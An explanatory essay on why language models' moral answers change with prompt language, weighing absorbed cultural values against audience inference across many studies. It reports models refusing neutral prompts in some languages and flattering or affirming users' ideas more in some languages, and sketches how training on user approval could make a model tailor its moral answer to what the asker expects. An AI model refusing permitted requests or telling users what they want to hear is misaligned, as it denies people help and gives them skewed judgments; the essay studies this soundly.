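# Why language models' moral answers change with the prompt language: absorbed cultural values or inferred audience expectations

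## What changes when a model is asked a moral question in another language

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and most work in dozens of languages. People can therefore ask the same model the same moral question in Arabic, Hindi or Spanish, and they do not always get the same answer. Researchers have measured these differences for several years and still disagree about how large they are and what causes them.

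In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, what a user who wants to join a weekend protest against new labour laws should say to a sister who thinks it is dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure her. In Chinese, it also offered reassurance, but it reliably discouraged the user from going, and in one reply it suggested lawful petitions instead. Only the language of the prompt had changed, so this is a language-only shift.

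One explanation is that the model absorbed a distinct set of values from Chinese text, and that a Chinese prompt activates them. If so, the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and a Swede practising her Chinese would get the same cautious advice as a resident of Shanghai.

The other explanation is audience inference, in which the model uses the prompt's language to guess who is asking and gives the answer that person seems likely to expect. If so, the language matters only as evidence about the user, and telling the model that she lives in Stockholm should remove most of the language's effect.

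In the protest example, ChatGPT readily gave advice in Chinese, so the language alone does not produce DeepSeek's caution. Something about the model produces it, and working out what that could be requires knowing how developers make these systems.

### Where the answers come from and how they become scores

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text in which English is heavily overrepresented. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a Spanish sermon, for example, it will continue the sermon in Spanish.

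In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it to follow instructions and give responses that people or automatic graders prefer. They often do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people's ratings as the reward. The model can pick up values in either pretraining or post-training. Hindi training text reflects its writers' opinions, and raters score some tones and opinions higher than others. A company can also train its model to handle a politically delicate subject in a particular way, and that training may affect its answers more in one language than in another.

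Researchers usually use surveys and scales designed for people to test whether a model's values have changed. The most common is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has covered religion, family, politics and sexual morality in many countries since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped its results on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular-rational values. Another set of scales, Hofstede's dimensions, is named after the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared questionnaires from IBM staff around the world and scored countries on traits such as individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal authority. Moral foundations questionnaires measure how much weight someone gives to concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) applied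 this framework to several multilingual models and found that each model's English answers differed significantly from its answers in other languages on several of the six foundations.

Some survey questions make little sense for a machine. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) left out items on happiness and trust in one's neighbours, which depend on personal experience, and kept those on political, social and ethical values. The remaining items have answer scales ranging from three points to ten.

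Researchers then have to turn the model's answer into a number. They can ask for a rating, or let the model write freely and have a person or another model label the text. A third method lists the options under letters and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used this third method on questions from the European Values Study that human translators had prepared in eight languages. For every question they tried all 120 orders of the five options, both letters and numbers as labels, and three ways of ending the prompt, which makes 5,760 versions of one question across the eight languages.

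The researchers measured consistency as the share of versions of a question that produced the model's most frequent answer. Of more than thirty models, only seven scored above 40% on a first set of ten questions, where random answering would give 20%. The most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 59% on the full set of 24. When the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", its score for the same answers rose to 77%. A good deal of apparent inconsistency, between languages or within one, therefore depends on how finely the scale is divided.

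### Anthropic's study of real conversations

The largest body of evidence from everyday use is *Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in July 2026. Its researchers sampled 309,815 anonymized conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. They included roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

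The 2026 team started with 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had extracted from conversations with earlier Claude models. A "value" here is any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates. The team merged these values into 339 broader ones and had Claude mark each as present or absent in every conversation. Claude also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, and the researchers controlled for all of these. They then reduced the 339 values to four axes, based on which values tend to appear together.

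| Axis | What it contrasts | Languages that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodating the user's wishes, or guarding against harm | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Encouragement and care, or accuracy and precision | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Explaining at length, or doing only the task | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
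| Candor vs. Execution | Openness about uncertainty, or a polished and confident result | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most across languages on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that one user shows to Claude in Hindi and another in Russian. The two users could end up with different ideas of how good the plan is.

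That example shows how far the study reaches into morality. Most of what changed between languages was manner, and the researchers did not compare verdicts on abortion or euthanasia. A difference in manner can also be a difference in judgment, as with the business plan, but a warmer tone in Hindi is weak evidence that the model holds different moral views in that language. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out.

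The researchers say they do not know what causes the differences. They suspect the training data, since some languages have much less of it and in some the mix may lean towards certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. They also suggest that Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language. They list other possible influences, including signals of a user's age, profession or region, some as subtle as tone and style. Uneven training data would fit the idea that the model absorbed a cluster of values, and signals about the user would fit the idea that it infers what its audience expects.

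Conversations of this kind cannot settle the matter, however many there are, because users were not randomly assigned their languages. People who write to Claude in Hindi differ from people who write in Russian in where they live, what work they do and how formally they address a stranger, among other things. The controls adjust for differences in task, topic and expressed values only so far as Claude's labels record them, so they miss a courteous opening line or a user's evident pride in a draft if no label captures it. Anthropic lists mirroring the user's tone and formality among the distinctive behaviours of Sonnet 4.6, so some of the warmth in Hindi could have started with the users.

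An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the prompt once and translating it. This isolates the effect of the language but leaves two possible explanations for it, because translation changes both the text the model processes and the clue about who is asking.

### Two tests with translated questions

In an informal test in March 2026, a tester asked four language models to rate a set of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by their value to society. The models, all at or near the frontier at the time, were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tester asked each model 20 times in each of four languages and averaged the ratings.

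Prompting in Arabic shifted the models' ratings in broadly similar directions. Ratings for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, while those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general were higher. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The two larger models varied more across languages than the two smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their average standard deviations were 6.0 and 6.9 points, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models.

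Some of the results do not fit a simple cultural explanation. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly, which one would not expect from surveys of public opinion in China. Sonnet 4.6 rated almost everything between 60 and 70 in every language except Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. The refusals look more like a safety behaviour triggered by the Hindi wording than an expression of Indian values, though the test could not establish their cause.

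Five months earlier, Piper had concluded nearly the opposite in an essay for the magazine The Argument. She argued that chatbots express secular, liberal values more or less regardless of the language. She wrote 15 questions based on the WVS, some copied from it and others recast as requests for advice, and paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language. The answers to most questions were very similar. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. When a question was written as if by a woman whose husband had hit her, they all replied that it was not her fault.

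Piper did find differences in open-ended answers. When asked which qualities children should learn at home, ChatGPT began with good manners in Chinese and with tolerance and respect in English. But DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first in Chinese, which weakens the explanation that Chinese culture caused the difference. Piper thinks people are too quick to see culture in what is often random variation.

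Both tests can be right, partly because they differ in how small a shift they can detect. Five answer options spread over a range of 100 points are each about 20 points wide, so a model whose ratings vary by six or seven points between languages will often choose the same option in every language. An average of 20 ratings can reveal a shift of that size, but someone reading three answers per language and looking for clear differences will probably miss it.

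The choice of topics also affects how stable a model's answers appear. Answers about gender equality were stable in both tests, and Labat and colleagues saw something similar in their survey data. They computed the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 when every version of a question gets the same answer and about 1.58 when agreement, neutrality and disagreement are equally common. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it was 0.26 on whether employers should prefer men over women, 0.19 on same-sex parents, and 1.56 on whether work should come before leisure. These figures mix the effects of language and option order, but the researchers also found robust language-specific answers in all seven of their consistent models, though only on certain questions. A questionnaire with many questions about equality and discrimination will therefore make models' answers look stable across languages.

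The form of the question may also affect the answer. The March test used a direct rating of homosexuality, and the rating was lower in Arabic. Piper instead used a message from a parent who wrote that their son was gay and that they didn't believe in that, and ChatGPT recommended listening without judgment in every language. The message reveals the parent's attitude in any language, so the choice of language adds less information about it. ChatGPT's advice also went against that attitude, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of audience inference, in which models tell users what they seem to want to hear. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 WVS items to Claude Sonnet both as survey questions and as natural requests for advice. Repeating that comparison in several languages would show how much of the disagreement between the March test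 and Piper's results comes from the form of the question alone.

Finally, the two tests support different claims. Piper tested, in effect, whether chatbots adopt the majority views of the people who speak a language, while the March test measured whether their answers change at all. A model can be far more liberal in Arabic than most Egyptians are and still be slightly less liberal in Arabic than in English. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that the model they tested gave meaningfully different moral judgments in different languages, but that these differences did not reproduce those between national populations. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) likewise found that models gave a homogenized and rather liberal picture of the world's moral views, with no convincing sign that multilingual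 models were more accurate than monolingual ones.

The two tests also used different models, which may have reasoned in different languages. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its chat window, worked through a question in English before replying in another language, which might make its answers differ less between languages.

### Differences that need neither explanation

A model's score can change with the language because translation changed the question, regardless of absorbed values or the audience. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. They found literal translation insufficient, and they doubt that even a complete rewrite would make prompts fully equivalent. For example, a prompt about T.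 S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would assist with copyright infringement, but the Cantonese reviewers were judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. A model could therefore be right to refuse in one setting and help in the other.

A model's poor grasp of a language can look like a moral position. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave three models four moral dilemmas in seven languages. In most languages, GPT-4 resolved one dilemma the opposite way from how it did in English. To find out why answers reversed, the researchers told the models to follow an ethical policy stated in the prompt, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. They called it bias when the policy required a different answer but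 the model kept its original one. They called it confusion when the policy supported the original answer but the model abandoned it, which suggested that it may not have understood the dilemma.

GPT-4 followed the policies correctly 93% of the time in English and 63% in Hindi. Agarwal and colleagues could not say whether the biases they found reflected culture or just poor performance. Models have improved since then, but a test of values in a less common language still needs a comprehension check. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model in the exercise by Vij and colleagues replied with a garbled biography of a film star.

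Refusals also distort scores. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Sonnet 4.6 refused more in Hindi than in English, so researchers cannot correct for refusals with a single rule about English. If a model would rate a topic at 80 in both languages but refuses half the time in one, coding each refusal as a neutral 50 lowers that language's average to 65, even though the model's expressed opinions are the same. Dropping refusals can remove the most contested topics from the comparison. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded every survey question that at least one model refused completely, including one on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Some refusals are also hard to spot. Vij and colleagues note that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid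 a direct no.

Models may also use an answer scale differently in different languages. If a model favours the first option on a list more strongly in Czech than in English, the gap will look like a difference of opinion unless the researcher shuffles the options in both. A tendency to rate everything lower in one language would have the same effect on a scale from 0 to 100, but researchers could detect it by including neutral items such as public libraries. This is less of a concern for the Arabic results of March 2026, because ratings for religion rose while those for homosexuality fell, and a uniform shift would move both in the same direction.

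Finally, the differences may come from the grader. Many studies use one model to label or score another's answers, and the grading model may treat languages unequally. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that switching the language reversed 10–14% of model judges' verdicts. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were inconsistent on parallel answers in different languages and especially poor in languages with little training data. Larger judges were no more consistent. In the government institutes' exercise, the automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones.

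In Anthropic's study, the largest, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the value labels, according to The Decoder, so a Claude model was grading Claude models. Anthropic checked the labelling by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. For example, Hindi makes a speaker choose between more and less respectful words for "you". A grader that counts the respectful word as warmth would rate Claude as warmer in Hindi even if Claude said the same thing in every language.

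## How text in each language could leave its own cluster of values

A model's Arabic and English answers may still differ after careful translation, a comprehension check and fair grading. The absorbed-values explanation attributes the remaining difference to pretraining. Text in different languages comes from different people, who write about different things. Even on a shared topic, such as couples living together before marriage, most writers in one language may disapprove while those in another hardly mind.

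A model trained to predict text will tend to learn this difference. Suppose 60% of sentences about such a couple end in a disapproving word in language A and 20% do in language B, and the training text contains equal numbers of these sentences in each language. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives disapproval a 40% probability in both languages, its average penalty is 0.97 bits. If it uses the correct probability for each language, the average falls to 0.85. The reduction is small, but it recurs across all such sentences, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in whatever direction lowers the penalty.

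When someone later asks about cohabitation in language A, the wording of the question can lead the model to predict disapproval without inferring who is asking. But the same training also rewards the model for using any other clue to the next word, including signs of who the writer is. The absorbed-values explanation therefore requires that the language still influence the answer when other clues suggest a different one.

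### More than a list of opinions

A model could learn that Arabic writers tend to disapprove of premarital sex without learning anything more general. If it has instead absorbed a cluster of values, its answers to related questions should change together. An Arabic prompt that lowers the model's rating of premarital sex should also shift its answers on modest dress or obedience to parents, in whatever direction the underlying value implies. The shift should extend to cases that no Arabic writer has discussed, such as whether an unmarried couple may share a cabin on a flight to Mars.

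A value should also affect what the model does. A user might ask the model to draft rules for a school trip, once in Arabic and once in English. If the model rates premarital sex differently in the two languages but writes the same rules, it has probably learned how people talk about premarital sex in Arabic without absorbing the value itself.

If text in each language leaves its own cluster of values, a base model's moral answers should shift with the prompt language even before any post-training. The language should also still have some effect when users state their nationality, because the cluster depends on the language rather than the person.

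The informal test of March 2026 slightly supports coherence, since the Arabic ratings on sex, abortion and religion generally moved together in a conservative direction. But a model answering from a stereotype of Arabic speakers would produce the same pattern.

Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, offers one way to describe such a cluster. It began as a theory of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through reinforcement. For example, when someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, this leaves an influence on decisions in similar situations. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a later appraisal,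 suggests that the theory might extend to AI, since developers often train AI systems by reinforcement too. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will be a coherent optimiser or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

In shard theory's terms, Arabic would activate one set of shards and English another. The theory fits language models only loosely, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for obtaining a desired outcome. Shard theory also doesn't specify which feature of the context activates a shard. A shard could respond to signs of a devout user rather than to Arabic itself, so the theory is also compatible with audience inference.

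### Why the clusters might merge

A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for all its languages, so what it learns about loyalty from English text can affect its answers in Hindi. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites interpretability research suggesting that models process concepts from different languages with largely the same neurons. On that account, the model does much of its reasoning in a shared space centred on English, then converts the result into the language of the reply. If moral concepts work this way, changing the prompt language might change little beyond the phrasing.

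English also supplies far more text than any other language. Where a language has little text, a model will often predict better by carrying over what it learned from English. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) looked for this carryover by comparing XLM-R, a multilingual model, with five models each trained on a single language. All six were encoders, an older type of model that fills in missing words and turns sentences into lists of numbers. They gave each model questions of the form "Should I...?" with different verbs, found the direction in which the resulting lists of numbers varied most, and used that direction as a scale from bad to good.

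Scores from the separate German and English models correlated at 0.89, while the German and English scores within XLM-R correlated at 0.95. The correlation with English also rose for Chinese, from 0.91 to 0.94, but stayed at 0.86 for Arabic and fell slightly for Czech. English seems to have made the scores in some languages more like its own, but not in others.

Translated text also tends to make a model's values more alike across languages, because a translated article carries its original author's views into the new language. Hämmerl and colleagues also examined a version of XLM-R trained on matched translations. Its scores agreed so closely across languages that the researchers thought this training had more or less removed the cultural differences.

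Many languages have no single culture for a model to absorb. People write Arabic in Morocco and Iraq, and Spanish in Spain and Peru. Hämmerl and colleagues expect a model to merge these cultures to some degree, and the blend may not resemble the values of any one country.

### The first tests, in 2022

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, looked for absorbed values in three multilingual encoders. They turned questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey into sentences with a missing word, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is...", and compared each model's scores for "important" and "unimportant". They tested 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region, including Greek, Korean and Tagalog.

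On the WVS questions, 42% to 51% of language pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But no model's scores correlated significantly with either survey's results across countries. With only 13 countries, a correlation had to be strong to count as significant, so the study could have missed a modest one.

The disagreement between models is harder to explain by absorption. Two of the three, mBERT and XLM, had learned from Wikipedia. If models absorb distinct values from text in each language, these two should have ranked the languages similarly. Their scores correlated moderately on ethical values (0.61) but hardly at all on religious values (0.09). Arora and colleagues took this as a sign that small choices in training can greatly affect the values a model picks up.

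Some of the apparent moral differences in these models were errors. Hämmerl and colleagues compared film subtitles in German and English and inspected the sentence pairs whose scores differed most. These large gaps mostly pointed to problems with the models rather than cultural differences. For example, XLM-R gave "Pures Gift", which means "pure poison", a positive score in German, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word.

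One result favours absorption. Hämmerl and colleagues found that some differences between the single-language models also appeared between the same languages in XLM-R. Nobody had trained these encoders to please a user, so sycophancy is an unlikely cause. But they were small models that relied heavily on individual words, and they reveal little about how a modern chat model reaches a moral judgment.

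### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested much more capable models and tried to connect their answers to the training text. The 13 open-weight models came from five families, had 2 to 70 billion parameters, and answered questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the four sets of moral questions came from English sources and one from a Chinese source, and the researchers machine-translated all three. For the fourth, UniMoral, native speakers of each language had judged dilemmas in that language. The models had to reason step by step in the language of the question before giving a verdict.

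On the questions from English sources, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from their Russian ones in 20% and from their Chinese ones in 21%. Some of these differences may not be due to language, since a change of wording can also change a model's answer within one language.

Farid and colleagues also measured how well the models' verdicts matched people's judgments, using weighted F1, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. On Chinese questions, the models did best when prompted in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. On UniMoral, they matched native judgments much better in some languages than in others. If each language activated its speakers' values, one would expect Chinese to come first on the Chinese questions, and the match with native judgments to be about equally good in every language.

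| Language | Match with native speakers' judgments on UniMoral (weighted F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These scores fit uneven competence across languages better than six sets of values. Guessing between two actions would score about 0.5, so the Hindi result may partly reflect missing or unusable answers. In one example, a person stops exercising because their trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. A model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but gave no usable verdict in Hindi. In Arabic it rejected the excuse, reasoning that the trainer could no longer train effectively and that continuing with her was pointless. That looks more like a misreading of the story than an effect of Arab culture.

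The explanations for the verdicts were more alike. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B rate how much each explanation from Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for overall welfare, had the largest share in five of the six languages, at 38% to 56%. In Hindi, duty-based ethics had the largest share, at 38%. Appeals to divine command made up 3% or less in every language, including Arabic. An expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi largely agreed with Llama's ratings.

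This convergence is weaker evidence against separate clusters than it seems, because many of the prompts told the model which kind of ethics to apply. One Hindi prompt, for example, began by telling the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. If the prompts name the same theory in every language, the model's explanations will be similar whatever values it has absorbed.

The researchers counted morally loaded words in the translated questions to test whether the models weighed values as human communities do. Words linked to loyalty made a "permissible" verdict more likely in Hindi and less likely in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This pattern partly fits research on community-oriented values in South Asia. But English, Russian and Chinese shared a single profile, in which care and fairness counted in favour of an action while loyalty, authority and sanctity counted against it.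 If Russian and Chinese text had each left its own cluster of values, the profiles should have differed more.

Farid and colleagues then used UniMoral, where the people who judged the dilemmas had also filled in a moral foundations questionnaire. The researchers tested whether these people's values predicted the models' choices. Care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 dilemmas per language, the test could have missed weak associations. It is also indirect, because a community's respect for authority does not necessarily favour either of the two actions in a particular dilemma.

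#### Tracing answers to the training text

The developers of one model, OLMo-2-32B, have made its training data searchable. Farid and colleagues used a tool called OLMoTrace to look for phrases in the model's answers that also occur word for word in that data. They traced 26,382 answers in English and about 7,000 in the other five languages.

Only about 3% of the words in the English answers came from matching phrases, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Of the matching text, 86% was in the step-by-step reasoning and about 1% in the verdict itself. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from its training text rather than copying moral judgments from it. The tool's settings may partly explain the low figures, because they capped the density of matches at 5%. An absorbed value also need not produce copied phrases, because if it generalises to new cases,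 as a cluster should, the model will express it in wording that isn't in the training text.

Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, including 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. This is almost inevitable, since a Chinese phrase can hardly match a page in English, so the origin of the pages is more informative. For English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most pages came from the corresponding part of the world. For Arabic and Spanish, the researchers could not tell where many of them came from. Among the ten pages that matched most often, English ones were the most common for Arabic and Hindi.

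Answers in Russian shared phrases with Russian pages, so the conditions for absorption were at least present. But Farid and colleagues say that a match does not establish that those pages influenced any verdict. OLMo-2 also learned mainly from English, so it is a poor model for finding strong clusters of values in other languages.

### When the language moves answers the wrong way

In some experiments, changing the prompt language moved a model away from the culture associated with the new language, which Hu and colleagues call cultural reversal. They gave psychological tasks in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, repeating each task 100 times per model and language. For drawing tasks, they used the same companies' image generators. The tasks measured styles of thinking and feeling rather than morality, but they test the same idea, that a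 model prompted in a language takes on the outlook of its speakers.

In one task, the models described a picture and mentioned more objects when prompted in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1). This is the opposite of the pattern expected from earlier studies, in which East Asian participants mentioned more of the background than Americans did. Hu and colleagues suspect that English makes the models wordier, and longer descriptions usually name more things.

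Another task asked which two of three things belong together, for example a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asian participants more often pair the seagull with the sky, because of how the two relate, while Americans more often pair the two animals. ERNIE made fewer relational pairings in Chinese than in English, scoring 5.3 against 6.8. Averaged across both models, language made almost no difference, which implies that GPT-4o rose from about 7.3 in English to 8.9 in Chinese, as the human studies would predict. Only ERNIE reversed the human pattern, so the Chinese language itself does not explain the reversal.

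Some effects followed the human pattern. When the models explained why a worker kept arriving late, Chinese prompts led them to put slightly more weight on collective causes and slightly less on individual ones. Chinese prompts also produced drawings with more objects. But when the models rated how often they would ideally feel various emotions, English prompts raised the scores for both excitement and calm, although American participants favour excitement and Chinese participants favour calm. Raising both scores looks more like a habit in how the models use the scale than a cultural preference.

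Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing moral and political values in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They collected 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored what agreeing with each would imply on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They then asked two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, to agree or disagree with every statement in both English and Chinese.

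Most of the 24 comparisons (four models on six dimensions) showed no significant difference between the languages. The researchers name four exceptions, two for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 was more oriented to the long term in Chinese, as surveys of China would suggest. DeepSeek was less accepting of hierarchy in Chinese (−0.43) than in English (−0.22) on a scale from −2 to 2, although Chinese respondents score high on power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy.

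These results make a large, general effect of Chinese unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. Only 24 of the statements concerned long-term orientation, and only 48 concerned indulgence. Llama's power distance score moved as far as DeepSeek's, in the opposite direction, but the researchers do not list it among the exceptions. The statements were also machine-translated, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

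Negru and colleagues found larger differences between the American and Chinese models, and concluded that models reflect the countries where companies develop them. That conclusion is shaky because their chart of national patterns leaves out every statement on which the two groups agreed. On the full set of statements, DeepSeek looked more American than Chinese on several dimensions. If a model's origin does matter more than the prompt language, post-training may be the cause, as Negru and colleagues suspect.

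### A corpus is not a sample of a population

Most of these studies compare a model's answers with surveys of people who speak the language. The people who wrote the training text are not a representative sample of those speakers, so a model could learn its answers from text in that language and still not match the surveys.

In a hypothetical group of 100 speakers of a language, 30 approve of some practice and 70 disapprove. The 30 care a great deal about it and write five posts each, while the other 70 write one each. The corpus then contains 150 approving posts and 70 disapproving ones. A model that absorbed this corpus perfectly would approve about 68% of the time, and a researcher who compared it with a survey of the speakers would find the majority view reversed.

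Real corpora are skewed in similar ways. Arora and colleagues point out that a small, unrepresentative group of editors writes Wikipedia in each language, and that collections of web pages over-represent people with internet access. People may also express themselves differently online than to an interviewer. They seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so a widely shared norm may appear in text less often than a contested one. In the March 2026 test, two models gave homosexuality relatively high ratings in Chinese. Those ratings could therefore come from Chinese text, if the people who discuss the subject at length in Chinese tend to be sympathetic.

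This defence can explain away almost any result. To keep the absorbed-values explanation testable, researchers would have to measure the attitudes in the training text and predict from them how a model's answers will shift. They could also train otherwise identical models on different text in the same language and see whether the answers follow the text. Short of that, they can check whether models that learned from similar text shift in the same direction. The two Wikipedia encoders did so only on some topics. ERNIE and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions when they paired words, but Baidu and OpenAI probably used different Chinese text, so that result is harder to interpret.

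A good match with surveys would not prove absorption either. A model that inferred that its Arabic-speaking user was a devout Egyptian, and tailored its answers accordingly, might match Egyptian opinion better than a model that had absorbed the values of the whole Arabic web.

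## How a model could answer to what it thinks the asker expects

If audience inference is the explanation, writing a prompt in Arabic affects a model's answer only because the language is evidence about who is asking. The model learns to use such evidence during pretraining, because signs of a writer's country, age or opinions help it predict the next word.

The language of a prompt can reveal a lot about where the user lives. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of a chatbot's users live in Arabic-speaking countries, and that they write to it in Arabic 60% of the time, while everyone else does so 0.5% of the time. When a prompt arrives in Arabic, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives an 83% chance that the user lives in an Arabic-speaking country.

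The model can then use that background to predict an opinion. If it estimates that 80% of these users and 30% of all others disapprove of premarital sex, it should estimate that 72% of people who ask in Arabic disapprove. If the chance of an Arab background is about 4% for an English prompt, the estimate falls to 32%. These estimates may be inaccurate because they come from what the training text suggests about Arabic speakers, including stereotypes, so an answer could shift towards an opinion that few Arabic speakers hold.

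The model's estimate of what the user thinks changes its answer only if training has given weight to the user's approval. Suppose the model gives whichever answer *a* has the highest value of *Q(a) + λA(a)*, where *Q* is how good the answer is in every other respect, *A* is the probability that the user will approve of it, and *λ* is the weight that training gave to approval. Let a tolerant answer about premarital sex have a *Q* of 0.6 and a disapproving one 0.4. In English, the model gives the tolerant answer at any *λ*, but in Arabic it switches to the disapproving one once *λ* exceeds about 0.45. Below that threshold, it gives the tolerant answer in both languages, although its estimate of what the user thinks is the same as above it. No trained model contains this formula as such, but it shows how a model could know what a user expects without adjusting its answer to match.

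If language works this way, other evidence about the user should affect the answer too. An English prompt that mentions paying in dirhams should shift the answer in the same direction as an Arabic prompt, though perhaps less. The shift should be small when a user writes in Arabic but says she is a Swedish student. Japanese should reveal more than Spanish about where a user lives, because most Japanese speakers live in one country. The shift should be largest on topics where the model predicts the most disagreement between speakers of the two languages.

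Training on approval can also tie an answer to a language even if the model infers nothing about the user. If Arabic-speaking raters give low ratings to tolerant answers about premarital sex, the model can learn to be stricter whenever it writes Arabic. That habit would come from raters' approval but behave like an absorbed value, so the Swedish student would get the strict answer too.

### Implicit personalization as a causal graph

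*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from how a question is phrased and tailoring the response to it. Its example is "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American, so the answer should be brown, whereas someone who writes "colour" probably means a black and white ball.

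They describe the process with four variables. The prompt *X* affects both the meaning *S* that the model extracts and the background *B* that it infers, and *S* and *B* both affect the response *Y*. The background is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some of its effect. Implicit personalization takes place if there are two backgrounds, *b₀* and *b₁*, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)).

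The "do" means that someone sets the background from outside instead of observing it. In words, if someone could switch the model's guess from American to British while leaving everything else alone, the distribution of its responses would change.

Jin and colleagues considered interpretability methods at the time unable to find *B* inside a model and set it, so they used what they call indirect intervention. For many questions, each written in the style of one background, they rewrote the question in the style of another while preserving its meaning, then compared the two responses. For numerical responses, the test checks whether the average difference is zero, and for text, whether the typical similarity falls below a chosen threshold.

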